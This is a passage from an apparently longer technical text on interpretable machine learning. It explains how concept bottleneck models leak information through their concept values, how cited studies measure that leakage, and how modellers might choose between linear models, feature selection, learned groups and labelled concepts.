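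*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a concepts-task leakage score. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the model's number for a concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. In the example, the fever number removes all the uncertainty and the true presence of fever removes 38%, so the score for fever is 0.62. A second score measures how much more the concept numbers reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

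Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on artificial images, both of which predicted the concepts and the outcome perfectly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped to predict that the person was male.

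Leakage has causes that a modeller can look for. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from their datasets, so that the rest no longer determined the outcome, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. If no concept covers metastases, training may encode that information in the number for tumour grade. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the second part of the model was linear but the true relationship was not. Training then distorts the concepts to make up for what the linear part can't express.

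The surest remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to yes or no before using it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc way of limiting the information that gets through. Rounding leaves each concept with only two values, so a NAM can do nothing with them that a linear model can't. If the linear model isn't accurate enough, the modeller needs to add terms for pairs of concepts.

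The bird classifier uses unrounded attribute scores. On CUB, the NAM has 76.3% accuracy and the linear model 74.5%. The NAM's curves may gain those 1.8 points by making better use of how strongly an attribute shows, or by picking up leaked information. To find out which, one could retrain both models on the true attribute labels, where curves can't help.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage doesn't have to be eliminated, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. To recognize a reptile, for example, a model needs to know about scales, and if nobody labelled scales, it has to get that information some other way. In tests on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. The paper also points out that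 a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if important concepts are missing. It proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when people supply the true concepts.

This answers the worry about corrections, since the doctor in the example would no longer make the prediction worse. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a curve means, because the number called fever may still contain information about coughs. An additive model could instead put the missing information into a separate term, labelled, say, "everything else", that receives the raw input. The modeller can then measure how much of the variation in the predictions comes from that term. If it is 10%, the concepts explain most of the variation, and if it is 70%, their curves leave most of it unexplained. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can come to rely too heavily on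 such a term, so the share needs checking after every training run.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the concepts-task leakage score for four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it predicts the outcome directly from the image, so little information can leak through its concepts.

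Nobody can compute these scores for CAT's groups, because the scores compare each number with a true value, which CAT's numbers don't have. CAT corresponds to a concept bottleneck model that trains its concepts only to predict the outcome, and Parisini and colleagues would expect the most leakage in that setting. CAT's only protection against leakage is restricting each encoder to its own columns, which is weak protection when columns in different groups are related, like heating and city.

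### Choosing between them

The right choice depends mostly on what people will need from the model. If someone may have to defend the effect of a single feature, such as race in a bail decision, learned groups are a poor choice, even if they shorten the explanation. The table lists the simplest option first.

| Choice | When it fits | What a reader can trace exactly | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
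| Plain linear model | It predicts about as well as a NAM on validation data, or nearly all features are yes-or-no | Everything, with one coefficient per feature | Curved effects, and the list is no shorter |
| Selection | A few dozen meaningful features predict nearly as well as all of them | Everything, with one curve per selected feature | Information in the other features, and perhaps a stable choice between correlated ones |
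| Learned groups, as in CAT | The features fall into natural groups, interactions matter, and readers need only an overview | The steps from the groups' numbers to the prediction | The effect of any single feature, and a clear meaning for each number |
| Labelled concepts | The raw inputs mean nothing to readers, as with pixels, and experts can label enough cases | The steps from the concepts to the prediction | The cost of labels, and either accuracy or clean meanings if the concepts are incomplete |
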